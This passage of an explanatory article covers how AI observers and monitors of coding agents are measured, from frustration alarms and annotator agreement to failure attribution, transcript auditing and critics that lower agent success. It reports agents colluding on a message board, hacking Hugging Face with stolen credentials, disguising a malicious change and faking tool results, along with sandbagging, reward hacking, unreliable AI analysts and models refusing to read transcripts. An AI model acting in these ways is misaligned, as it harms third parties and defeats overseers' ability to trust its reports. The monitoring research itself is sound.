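| 56 | Action 15 | 73.2% |
| 44 | Action 21 | 52.3% |
| 31 | Action 13 | 58.1% |
| 28 | Action 17 | 39.3% |

In every run, once the score crossed the threshold, the alarm stayed on until the end. The percentages therefore depend only on when the score crossed and how long the run was. The agent in the 56-action run eventually fixed its bug, with the alarm on for the last 41 actions. Two similar alarms, one for confusion and one for a sum of negative emotions, did no better. The three alarms were on for 39% to 83% of actions.

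In the first version of the paper, Modgil claimed that the agents' frustration stayed at the maximum because they did not recover from it as people do. A human developer this frustrated would typically step away, rethink the problem or ask for help, and the frustration would fade.

An erratum in the second version withdraws this explanation because two faults in the observer made recovery impossible whatever the agents did. The first fault was that the replay code set the elapsed time between actions to zero, when frustration was supposed to decay towards a baseline of 0.10 over time, halving the gap every 150 seconds. In one run, 43 actions triggered none of the rules, and none of the 18 emotions changed during them, even over ten consecutive actions at maximum frustration.

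The second fault was that no rule could lower an emotion. Across the five runs, the rules produced 221 signals, none with a negative change. Only hope counteracted frustration in the model, and no rule produced hope. When an agent reframed its problem, which might be a sign of recovery, the relevant rule added confusion.

A later search for words that suggest recovery found them in 21 of the 218 steps. Such wording doesn't prove that the agents had recovered, but if they had, the observer couldn't have registered it. This limitation doesn't affect the alarm rates or a separate finding that human annotators seldom agreed on when to intervene.

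### The same score with and without decay

Modgil's follow-up asks what would have happened with a working clock. Besides the emotional model, Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, used a much simpler accumulator that reads only whether each action produced an error. Let eᵢ be 1 if action i produced an error and 0 otherwise, and let Δt be the number of seconds between actions. The score is

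sᵢ = min(1, sᵢ₋₁ × 2^(−Δt/150) + 0.15eᵢ)

and the alarm is on whenever the score is at least 0.7. Suppose an agent's first seven actions fail and the next 33 succeed. The table shows how the alarm depends on the agent's speed.

| Time between actions | Score after action 7 | Score after action 40 | Alarm on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s (no decay) | 1.00 | 1.00 | Actions 5 to 40 |
| 1.5 s | 1.00 | 0.80 | Actions 5 to 40 |
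| 15 s | 0.86 | 0.09 | Actions 6 to 9 |
| 60 s | 0.53 | 0.00 | Never |

Without decay, any five errors turn the alarm on for the rest of the run, however far apart they are. Fixing the clock would not have fixed the alarm for an agent that takes 1.5 seconds per action, because the score decays too slowly. Once it reaches 1, it takes 77 seconds without errors, or about 50 successful actions, to fall to 0.7. At 60 seconds per action, the alarm can't turn on even if every action fails, because the score levels off at 0.62.

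The emotional model showed the same pattern when Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs with different intervals between actions.

| Time between actions | Runs in which frustration reached 0.7 | Median number of actions with the alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 1 s | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| 5 s | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| 15 s | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| 30 s | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| 60 s | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| 150 s or more | 0 of 20 | 0 |

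The agents' actions were identical in every row, so the silence at long intervals doesn't mean they had recovered. The score decays over time, whatever the agent is doing. An agent that waits ten minutes for a person to approve an action will have a low score when it resumes, even if it is still stuck.

Modgil concludes that an alarm of this kind has no range of speeds at which it reliably picks out particular moments. The interval at which the alarm stopped being almost constant varied between runs, from just over 1 second to 30, so the median of four alarms in the 15-second row is not a dependable exception. An engineer would have to match the decay rate to the agent's speed, and a slow test suite or a different model could then make that rate wrong.

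Modgil timed five debugging runs by a small model, GPT-5.4 mini, on small projects to see how fast a real agent works. The median interval was 1.53 seconds, and only 3% of intervals were longer than 5 seconds. The first version of the follow-up concluded from this that real coding agents in general would keep the alarm on. A second erratum limits the claim to the agent Modgil timed. It also cites a forthcoming companion paper in which agents based on frontier models worked more slowly and, in shorter sessions, gave the observer too little evidence for the score to reach its maximum.

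One remedy is to sound the alarm only when the score rises past 0.7, and not again until the score has fallen below 0.5 and risen back past 0.7. In every condition Modgil tested, this alarm sounded between zero and three times per run. In a live run of 32 actions it sounded once, while the original alarm was on for 25 actions. However, it can miss later trouble. In the example with 1.5 seconds between actions, the score takes 150 seconds, or 100 successful actions, to fall from 1 to 0.5. If the agent gets stuck again during that time, the alarm won't sound a second time.

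Another option is to count actions instead of seconds. CUSUM, a standard method for detecting changes in a series of measurements, can add 1 for each error and subtract 0.10 at every action:

gᵢ = max(0, gᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ − 0.10)

With an alarm at g ≥ 1, it gave the same alarms at every speed. It also lowers the score when the agent succeeds, which the emotional model's rules never did. But a score that doesn't depend on the clock still needs a sensible rate of recovery. With these settings, the alarm in the 40-action example would be on from the second action to the last.

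### A check for each error

Engineers should estimate the base rate, meaning the share of steps that need help in ordinary use, and calculate the precision they can expect at that rate. The test set should also include harmless runs that are easy to mistake for bad ones. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), three detectors flagged such runs more often than ordinary harmless ones, so leaving them out would have made the detectors look more precise.

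Welch and Bishop note that engineers usually measure a sensor's noise before running the filter. The equivalent for an observer is to take finished runs with known outcomes and count how often each clue, such as a failed test, was followed by real trouble. One noise figure per clue may not be enough, since the same error message may mean more in one kind of task than in another. Welch and Bishop describe a similar case, a head-tracking system in which readings from nearby beacons were less noisy than readings from distant ones. If each new reading during a run tends to reverse the change caused by the previous one, that suggests the observer gives new readings too much weight.

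One event can trigger several alarms, which leads to the same evidence being counted more than once. To prevent this, the observer can record which event in the trajectory caused each alarm, so that the harness counts each event only once. Developers can test for double counting by deleting one error message from a recorded run and replaying it. If five alarms disappear, all five came from that message and were one piece of evidence.

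The same mistake can affect the analysis of an observer. For each run, Modgil found the interval between actions at which the alarm stopped being almost constant. The emotional model and the simple accumulator were responding to the same errors, so their intervals had a correlation of 0.530, which looked like agreement between them. Once Modgil controlled for the error rate, the correlation was −0.007.

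**Missing channels.** Before concluding that agents don't recover, a researcher can write a short trajectory in which an agent clearly recovers, for example by finding the bug and passing every test, and check that the observer's score falls. Modgil's observer would have failed this check, and looking at the sign of the 221 signals would have exposed the fault even sooner. A researcher can also write a trajectory for each kind of trouble the observer is supposed to detect and check that the score rises.

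Replaying one trajectory at several speeds shows whether the alarms depend on time. If they do, the engineer needs to know how long the agent really takes between actions, including waits for slow tests or human approval. The engineer should also use the replay to check that the elapsed time reaches the code that uses it, since a value of zero causes no error and is easy to miss.

**Human emotional categories.** It helps to replace the name of an emotion with a description of what the code computes. "The agent's frustration never subsided" then becomes "a running total that nothing could reduce did not go down", which is clearly a fact about the observer. An emotional model should also have to outperform a plain count of errors. In Modgil's tests, the accumulator had no emotional categories but produced the same near-constant alarm at high speed and the same silence at low speed as the emotional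 model. Emotional categories might yet prove useful for some other purpose, but they weren't needed to produce these alarms. The 150-second half-life came from assumptions about people, and there is no obvious reason why a stuck agent should be less stuck 150 seconds later.

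## How is an observer's accuracy measured?

Researchers have measured an observer's accuracy by comparing its output with people's labels, errors that experts had already located, other observers' output, or the raw trajectory. None of these comparisons shows whether the observer's messages help the agent. Measuring that requires comparing runs with and without the observer.

### Agreement with human labels

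Modgil had three people label the 56-action run, one of the runs used to test the frustration alarm. Each annotator worked alone from the same written instructions. They marked any action at which the agent should pause, reflect on alternatives, or clarify what it was unsure about. The instructions said interventions should be the exception.

Annotator A flagged eight actions and annotator B flagged six. Three of these were the same, and neither flagged 45 of the others, so A and B agreed on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%. But two people who each flag only a few actions will agree on most of the rest even if they choose at random. The agreement expected by chance is

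(8/56 × 6/56) + (48/56 × 50/56) = 0.78

Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement exceeds this, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (0.857 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781) = 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Annotator C flagged 15 actions and agreed much less with the others.

| Pair | Actions both flagged | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
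|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 86% | 78% | 0.35 |
| A and C | 3 | 70% | 67% | 0.09 |
| B and C | 0 | 63% | 68% | −0.18 |

Krippendorff's alpha covers all three annotators at once. It compares how often two labels for the same action differ with how often two labels drawn at random from the whole set would differ. Each action has three pairs of labels, which makes 168 pairs, and 46 of them differ (27.38%). Of the 168 individual labels, 29 are flags, so two labels drawn at random would differ 28.74% of the time. Alpha is therefore

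α = 1 − 0.2738/0.2874 = 0.047

which is barely above chance. Krippendorff's tentative minimum for reliable data is 0.667. The annotators also disagreed about what kind of intervention the agent needed. C marked 13 actions for clarification, while A and B marked two each.

Modgil concludes that people can't reliably say when to intervene, so developers shouldn't tune an observer to match one person's labels. The advice is sensible, but one run is very weak evidence for the general claim. It shows that people with the same instructions can disagree this much, but not how often they do. One more shared flag would have raised A and B's kappa to 0.51, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.19. Some of the disagreement may also come from the instructions. One annotator at first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, apparently labeling the type of each step, so Modgil discarded those labels and explained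 the task again. Kappa also counts flags on actions 33 and 34 as a complete disagreement, even if both annotators were reacting to the same problem.

### Language models given the same instructions

Modgil then gave three language models the annotators' instructions. Each model judged every action twice, once with the agent's last three thoughts as context and once with the full trajectory so far. Annotator A had marked four actions for a pause, five for reflection and two for clarification. The table shows how many of each model's flags matched a flag of the same type from annotator A.

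| Judge | Context | Pause | Reflect | Clarify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Three thoughts | No flags | No flags | No flags |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Full trajectory | No flags | No flags | No flags |
| GPT-5.4 | Three thoughts | No flags | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full trajectory | 1 of 8 | 1 of 18 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude | Three thoughts | 0 of 7 | 2 of 13 | 1 of 12 |
| Claude | Full trajectory | 0 of 4 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 8 |

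The small model never flagged anything, so it agreed with annotator A about whether to intervene on 86% of actions. Its raw agreement with A matched annotator B's, but its kappa was zero.

The larger models did little better than chance. A judge that marked 18 actions for reflection at random would match 1.6 of A's five on average, and the two larger models matched one and two. Claude's results also varied between sessions with the same settings, from six actions marked for reflection in one to 13 in another.

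Modgil reports that the larger models intervened only when they had the full trajectory. That fits GPT-5.4 fairly well, but Claude flagged plenty of actions when it saw only three thoughts. More context cost more. GPT-5.4's two passes over this one run cost $13.87, compared with $1.19 for the small model. All three models are older than the current ones, and the table has too few labels, all from one annotator, to rank them.

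### Finding an error whose position is known

People may find it easier to agree on where a failed run went wrong than on when someone should have stepped in. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, experts recorded which agent was responsible, the step where it made the decisive error, and the reason. The three experts spent 84 hours on this, about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

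A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. To judge this, the experts imagine a run that keeps the earlier steps, replaces the mistake with a correct action, and adjusts the later steps to fit. They label the earliest decisive mistake. If this rule is taken literally, the label could go to an early mistake that the agent later corrected by itself, because the imagined run has no later mistakes either. In practice, the experts looked for the most serious error.

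Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a judge identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The table gives the results when the judge wasn't given the correct answer to the task, as is usual for an observer. An algorithm assembled most of the agent teams, and their runs lasted at most ten steps. The hand-built team, Magentic-One, had runs of up to 130 steps.

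| Method | Agent, generated teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, generated teams | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Whole log | 51.1% | 53.4% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| Step by step | 26.0% | 32.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Halving | 30.1% | 36.2% | 16.6% | 6.9% |

On the generated teams, every method was worse than a random guess at finding the step where the error occurred. Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the agent responsible, but it was poor for finding the exact step. On the hand-built team, however, this method's answer was within five steps of the error in 43.1% of runs. That could be enough for an observer that only needs to tell the planner which part of its work to check again.

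An observer also has a harder task than these judges. Every run in the benchmark had failed, so the judges never had to decide whether anything was wrong. When they read the whole log, they could see what happened after the error. The step-by-step method is the closest to watching a live run.

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labeled every error they could find in each run, instead of only one. Their benchmark contains 841 errors in 148 recorded runs of agents that searched for information or fixed software. Each label gives the error's category, position and impact, and the evidence for it. The position is a "span", the record of a single operation such as a model call or a tool call. A judge gets one score for the categories it reports, one for the positions, and a joint score that requires both to be right.

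Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best joint scores for position and category, 18.3% on the information tasks and 5.0% on the software tasks. It scored 54.6% and 23.8% for position alone, so it often found the right place but gave the error the wrong category. Length was also an obstacle, because the software runs averaged about 617,000 tokens and three of the eight models couldn't read all of them.

To check the labels, reviewers went through 63 of the runs and changed the labels on 5% to 6% of spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as high agreement between annotators, but the reviewers were revising existing labels, which probably made them less likely to disagree than if they had labelled the spans from scratch. In addition, about 71% of spans in the benchmark contain no error, so reviewers could leave most of them unchanged. This agreement needs to be corrected for chance, as does the 86% for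 annotators A and B.

The scores on both benchmarks are out of date because they come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Current models can read much longer inputs and reason better, so rerunning the benchmarks would be a better guide to choosing an observer today than the old results.

Newer benchmarks address some of these weaknesses. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents MP-Bench, which has 289 cases. Because experts can reasonably blame different steps, it keeps each expert's labels and reasons, and it grades a judge's reasoning as well as its answer. Automatic labeling can produce far more cases (the Aegis benchmark has 9,500), but the labels may be less reliable. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) focuses on long runs, which were the hardest in Who&When. Exact step accuracy there fell almost to zero on runs of 93 steps or more.

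### Whether observers agree with each other

When nobody has labeled the runs, developers can still test whether an observer gives the same answer twice, or the same answer as another observer. *Models watching models* (Olickel, 2026) reports results from Southbridge, which makes software for running agents, based on the company's own data. A fast classifier called Jev scored 220,297 tool calls and flagged 3,814 (1.73%) as dangerous. On a retry, about 1% of its decisions reversed.

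Flags are so rare that even with a 99% match, the remaining 1% affects many of them. If that 1% is a share of all calls and the total number of flags stays the same, about 1,100 of the 3,814 flagged calls (29%) would lose their flag on the second attempt, and as many other calls would gain one. Kappa would be about 0.7.

The consistency of an observer's answers also depends on the question. Southbridge asked Jev three times at each of 195 points in 13 runs how complete a task was, on a scale from 1 to 100. Jev gave the same number all three times at 149 points. At the point where its answers varied most, it gave 100, 100 and 1. When it instead had to choose among written descriptions of the state of the work, the three readings at that point were 71.6, 70.6 and 68.8.

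However, steadier readings aren't always more accurate. Southbridge also smoothed the percentages with a Kalman-like filter, which made the readings from one run about 72% less jumpy but made predictions of the remaining cost worse. Jev missed 8 of 18 hazardous calls that Southbridge had reviewed, and repeating the same requests wouldn't necessarily reveal this weakness.

Comparing an observer's readings with outcomes is a better test. Across 500 recorded runs, adding Jev's progress readings to ordinary counters reduced the error in predicting the remaining time by about 18% on runs held out for testing. Laziness, where an agent does less work than the task requires, was harder to measure. Jev disagreed with other observers about it and diagnosed laziness too often. When observers disagree like this, at least one is wrong, but finding out which requires going back to the runs.

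### Checking a summary against the transcripts

A summary can contain false statements, leave out important events, or describe real events in a misleading way. A large 2026 investigation encountered all three problems. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated on a message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and left most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They call these agents "often-unreliable".

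One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception used a smaller set of transcripts and missed that agents had learned to fake the results of their own tool calls. The investigators later found at least 96 successful cases of tampering through a search for it.

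In one error, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analyst reported the event but didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst, asked by the investigators to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Two observers built on the same model may share such a bias, so their agreement would be weak evidence that either is right.

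The investigators could check only some of the analysts' work by hand, because it ran to well over a thousand pages and short excerpts were hard to interpret without the surrounding transcript. They could, however, verify the answers to some questions. For example, to test whether the transcripts were complete, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and had an analyst search for the action that wrote each one. The analyst found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author for another six.

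They also had to estimate when each action took place, and tested the method by hiding times they already knew. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But the known times tended to cluster together, which made the test easier than estimating times in the gaps between clusters. OpenAI then supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

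Neither check measures how often the written summaries were wrong. Wijk and colleagues give no error rate and expect some errors remain. They think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes they found, but nobody could have read so much material in the days available. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, so the raw record wasn't entirely reliable either. The fakes they found were small and obvious, but a more careful fake could make a false summary appear to match the record.

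### How much AI investigators find

*How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark that measures what AI-written reports leave out. AI agents had used a wiki as a message board, and human researchers had published an investigation of it. The benchmark gives a model the wiki's logs and compares the model's report with 38 findings from the human investigation. A grader model scores how well the report covers each finding, and a half-covered finding earns nothing. Coverage makes up 70% of the total score, and the quality of the report's opening summary the other 30%.

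Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although an older model took over partway through most of its longer runs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it chose poorly what to include. Its coverage rose by six points when it was allowed 5,000 words instead of 3,000. An observer that writes short notes for a planner also has to choose what to include, and has less space.

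The scores depend on the quality of the human report, because a model gets no coverage credit for a true finding that the people missed. The grader's scores were within 0.1 of a person's on 26 of 30 findings, but the human scorers had seen the grader's scores and adjusted some of their own, so this probably overstates the agreement. The logs came from a wiki and didn't include the agents' reasoning, unlike the transcripts in the METR investigation.

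*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the simpler task of deciding whether a transcript contains misbehaviour. METR's reviewers had labeled the transcripts by hand. With false alarms held to 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on how its work is scored, and around 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models instructed to do it, so natural cases could be harder or easier to detect. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to read the transcripts.

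These results are far better than the early scores on finding errors, but they come from different tasks. The base-rate problem also remains. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging, an auditor with these rates would catch 80 of them and wrongly flag 495 others. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors aren't suitable where nearly every case must be caught, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

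Such an estimate corrects the share of flagged runs for the auditor's known errors. If q is the share of runs flagged, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the true share of misbehaving runs is

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 5.75%, which gives the correct share of 1%. However, when misbehaviour is rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. If the rate on the new runs is 6% and the auditor still assumes 5%, the estimate is 2.3%, more than double the true share.

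### What an accuracy report should contain

The table gives invented figures for an observer that warns when it expects a run to fail.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Unseen tasks | 500 runs, each on a different task that nobody used to build or tune the observer |
| Base rate | 60 of the 500 runs failed (12%) |
| Warnings | 75 warnings, 45 of them on runs that failed |
| Calibration | With a warning, the average stated chance of failure was 82%, and 60% failed; without one, it was 4%, and 3.5% failed |
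| Label agreement | Two people independently labeled 1,000 steps for whether the agent needed help; each flagged 60, and 40 were the same |
| Check against raw trajectories | 57 of 60 randomly chosen claims were correct; 20 full trajectories contained 31 important events, of which the observer mentioned 25 |

The test tasks must be new to the observer. If some steps of a run are in the training data and others are in the test, the observer can score well by recognising the task. Precision is also uncertain when it is measured on few warnings. Here it is 60% on 75 warnings, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 71%.

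A reader can use the base rate to recalculate the precision for other failure rates. The calibration figures show that this observer is overconfident when it warns.

Disagreement between human labelers limits how high an accurate observer can score. The two people who labeled the steps agree on 96% of them, with a kappa of about 0.65. An observer that copied one person's labels perfectly would have a precision and recall of only 67% against the other's. An observer that scores 67% could therefore be as good as a person, and one that scores 95% against one person's labels may have learned that person's habits.

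The sample from the raw trajectories should be random and large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. Even if all 60 claims had been correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%, and the hand check of Wink's judge covered only tens of verdicts. Reviewers also need to read some whole trajectories, because checking the observer's claims can't reveal events it never mentioned. They should choose those trajectories themselves. In the METR investigation, the AI analysts usually picked the passages that people read, which makes it harder to discover what the analysts overlooked.

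## Does accurate failure prediction improve an agent's results?

An observer can predict failure accurately and still make the agent worse. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites a February 2026 experiment in which a critic predicted failure well on recorded runs but made live agents succeed less often. This was probably because the critic interrupted many runs that were going well and seldom rescued the others.

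### An accurate critic that did harm

The experimenters fine-tuned a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, as a critic that estimates the probability that a run will fail. In offline tests it had an AUROC of 0.94. They then attached it to three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. If the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness either undid the agent's latest step or left the step in place and appended a warning. The warning contained only a statement that the action might lead to failure and a request to reconsider.

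The experiments used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article; 30 tasks from GAIA; and 202 household tasks from the text-based simulator ALFWorld. The table gives average success over three runs of each task.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Undo the step | Append a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
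| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | – |

The experimenters emphasize the 26 points that MiniMax lost on HotPotQA when the harness undid its steps. MiniMax lost even more on GAIA, though that estimate is rough because it comes from only 30 tasks. The experimenters calculated that they could reliably detect differences of about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance, but most of the other losses could be.

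The largest gain was 2.8 percentage points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where 52 of 606 runs succeeded instead of 35. Its p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test. The p-values in the experimenters' tables are uncorrected, and if this one is too, correcting for the four versions of the intervention they tried would raise it to about 0.056.

On HotPotQA, whenever the critic turned a success into a failure, the agent would otherwise have answered correctly in its first or second step. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in the film *Scream 2*. The agent already had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened at once and the agent started a search. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent used all 18 of its steps without answering. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

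The critic often interrupted good runs despite its high AUROC, which was 0.98 for Qwen alone. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs, 78 received three or more interventions, although only 42 of the same tasks had failed without the critic. At least 36 of the 58 tasks that had succeeded without it therefore received three or more interventions. A critic that ranks runs well can still interrupt most of the good ones if its threshold is too low or if it can intervene at every step.

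### Changing the threshold, the critic and the message

The experimenters tested several explanations for the losses. On HotPotQA with Qwen, they raised the threshold from 0.4 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and no setting matched the agent working alone. They also compared the critic with rules that ignored its predictions.

| When the harness undid a step | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At 20% of steps, chosen at random | 48.3% |
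| At 50% of steps, chosen at random | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic would | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeded 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic's estimate exceeded 0.7 | 54.0% |

At the 0.6 threshold, the critic did only 2 points better than random interventions at the same rate. The gap is uncertain, because the same settings had scored 54.7% in the main test. Even so, most of the harm seems to come from interrupting the agent at all, rather than from interrupting it at the wrong moments.

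A better-calibrated critic didn't clearly help either. Rescaling its probabilities cut the number of interventions per task by 71% for GLM, 26% for Qwen and 3% for MiniMax. But GLM's success rate on HotPotQA was slightly lower with the rescaled critic than with the original, and MiniMax's was 38.0% with both critics when the harness undid steps.

The experimenters also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but the best of these had an AUROC of 0.93, slightly below the small critic's. They never attached the larger critics to an agent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a much stronger model would work as the critic.

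Replacing the stock warning with a short explanation of the problem, written by the agent's own model, had mixed effects. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it achieved alone, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanations may have given the agent little new information, since its own model wrote them. A message that identifies the faulty part of an action may work better. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), a generic intervention lowered the accuracy of an agent's tool-call parameters on unfamiliar tasks, while a specific one raised it slightly.

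Finally, they calculated what a perfect predictor would achieve by intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail. Success on HotPotQA would rise by 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running the task twice and keeping the better result would add 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points. This comparison favors running twice, since it assumes a way to tell which of the two finished runs is right. But it also shows that these interventions were weak, because even with perfect timing they rescued fewer runs than starting again.

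### The break-even failure rate

An intervention can turn a failure into a success (a recovery) or a success into a failure (a disruption). Let p be the agent's failure rate without the observer, r the share of those failures that recover with it, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. The observer then adds pr to the success rate and removes (1 − p)d:

change in success = pr − (1 − p)d

This is positive only if

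p > d / (r + d)

If the recovery rate is 12% and the disruption rate is 56%, the observer helps only when the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of the time. For an agent that fails 89% of the time, the success rate changes by 0.89 × 12 − 0.11 × 56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. For one that fails 40% of the time, it changes by 0.40 × 12 − 0.60 × 56, a loss of about 29 points. The recovery and disruption rates are the same in both cases, but the second agent has more successful runs that the intervention can disrupt.

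The ratio of disruptions to recoveries depends on whether it compares counts or rates. In the set of 100 Qwen runs with 78 repeated interventions, there were 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. But 58 tasks had succeeded without the critic and 42 had failed, so the disruption rate was 19% and the recovery rate 17%, a ratio of 1.1 to 1. The reported MiniMax ratio of 7.3 disruptions per recovery is a ratio of counts. The HotPotQA figures imply about 30 disruptions and 4 recoveries per 100 tasks, or rates of 47% and 11%, which put the break-even point at 81%. Using 7.3 as the ratio of the rates would put it at 88%.

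Some of the recovery and disruption rates the experimenters published don't fit their measured success rates. One table, said to cover HotPotQA and GAIA, lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM. By those figures the critic clearly helped GLM, but GLM's success rate fell in seven of the eight comparisons on those benchmarks and stayed the same in the other. The table may count something other than whole runs, so the measured success rates are safer evidence.

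The formula is an identity, not a theory of how agents behave. It holds for any set of paired runs because the change in successes must equal recoveries minus disruptions, so testing it on the data used to calculate r and d can't disprove it. Whether it predicts results on other tasks depends on how well r and d carry over to them.

The researchers propose a pilot to decide whether to deploy the observer. An engineer runs about 50 tasks with and without it, estimates p, r and d, and deploys it only if p is comfortably above the break-even rate. They report that a pilot on ALFWorld correctly predicted the results on the full set. With GLM, the estimated threshold was 74% and the failure rate was 85.3%, so the rule predicted a benefit, but success rose by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

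A 50-task pilot can detect a large loss but not a small gain. With the rates in the example above and an agent that fails 40% of the time, the pilot would show a loss of about 29 points, give or take 15. With an agent that fails 89% of the time, it would show a gain of 4.5 points, give or take 11, and would yield only five or six successes from which to estimate the disruption rate. The experimenters therefore think the pilot is mainly useful for identifying when not to intervene. They doubt that rates measured on one kind of task, such as answering questions, carry over to another, such as coding, but they didn't test this.

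A small pilot can be enough to choose between models when their results differ widely. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared models, written skills and levels of harness in nearly 0.9 million runs. Choosing a model for each benchmark from a pilot of 20 labelled tasks gave higher performance at lower cost than always using the stronger model. Choosing separately for each task was no better than a simple fixed setup. But the models' scores differed by 7 to 61 points depending on the benchmark. Most observers produce much smaller differences, which are harder to detect in a small pilot.

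### Recoveries and disruptions that happen by chance

An agent may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, even without an observer. Comparing one run with the observer to one run without it will count this variation as a recovery or a disruption.

An agent's result on the same task often changes between attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested six combinations of model and settings, running each on 500 coding tasks ten times in each of two harnesses. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so its result varied on about 37% of tasks. Devstral-2, a stronger agent, had varying results on 27% of tasks. The best and worst scores from ten passes through the benchmark differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

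Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next token, didn't remove the variation. Rounding and the way servers batch requests can still change which token is chosen. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens and then differed in a few words. As a result, the model searched one file in the first run and a whole directory in the second, and only the second run fixed the bug.

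A hypothetical observer that never says anything shows how this affects the formula. Of 100 tasks, the agent always solves 40, never solves 20, and has an even chance on the other 40, so it solves 60 on average. Between two runs, about 10 tasks will change from failure to success and 10 from success to failure. The silent observer therefore appears to have a recovery rate of 10/40, or 25%, and a disruption rate of 10/60, or 17%.

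On these tasks the errors cancel, and the formula correctly gives a change of zero. But if an engineer applies the same rates to harder tasks, on which the agent fails 70% of the time, the predicted gain is 0.70 × 25 − 0.30 × 17, or about 12.5 points, even though the observer does nothing.

Chance may account for many of Qwen's changes on HotPotQA. If keeping the better of two ordinary runs adds 11 points, then about 11 tasks in 100 must fail the first time and succeed the second, and about as many must do the reverse. The critic's 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries are within that range. In a smaller analysis from the same experiment, the gain from two runs was 5.3 points, which would mean that chance explains about half of the disruptions. Chance can't explain MiniMax's net loss of 26 points, because random changes in the two directions roughly cancel.

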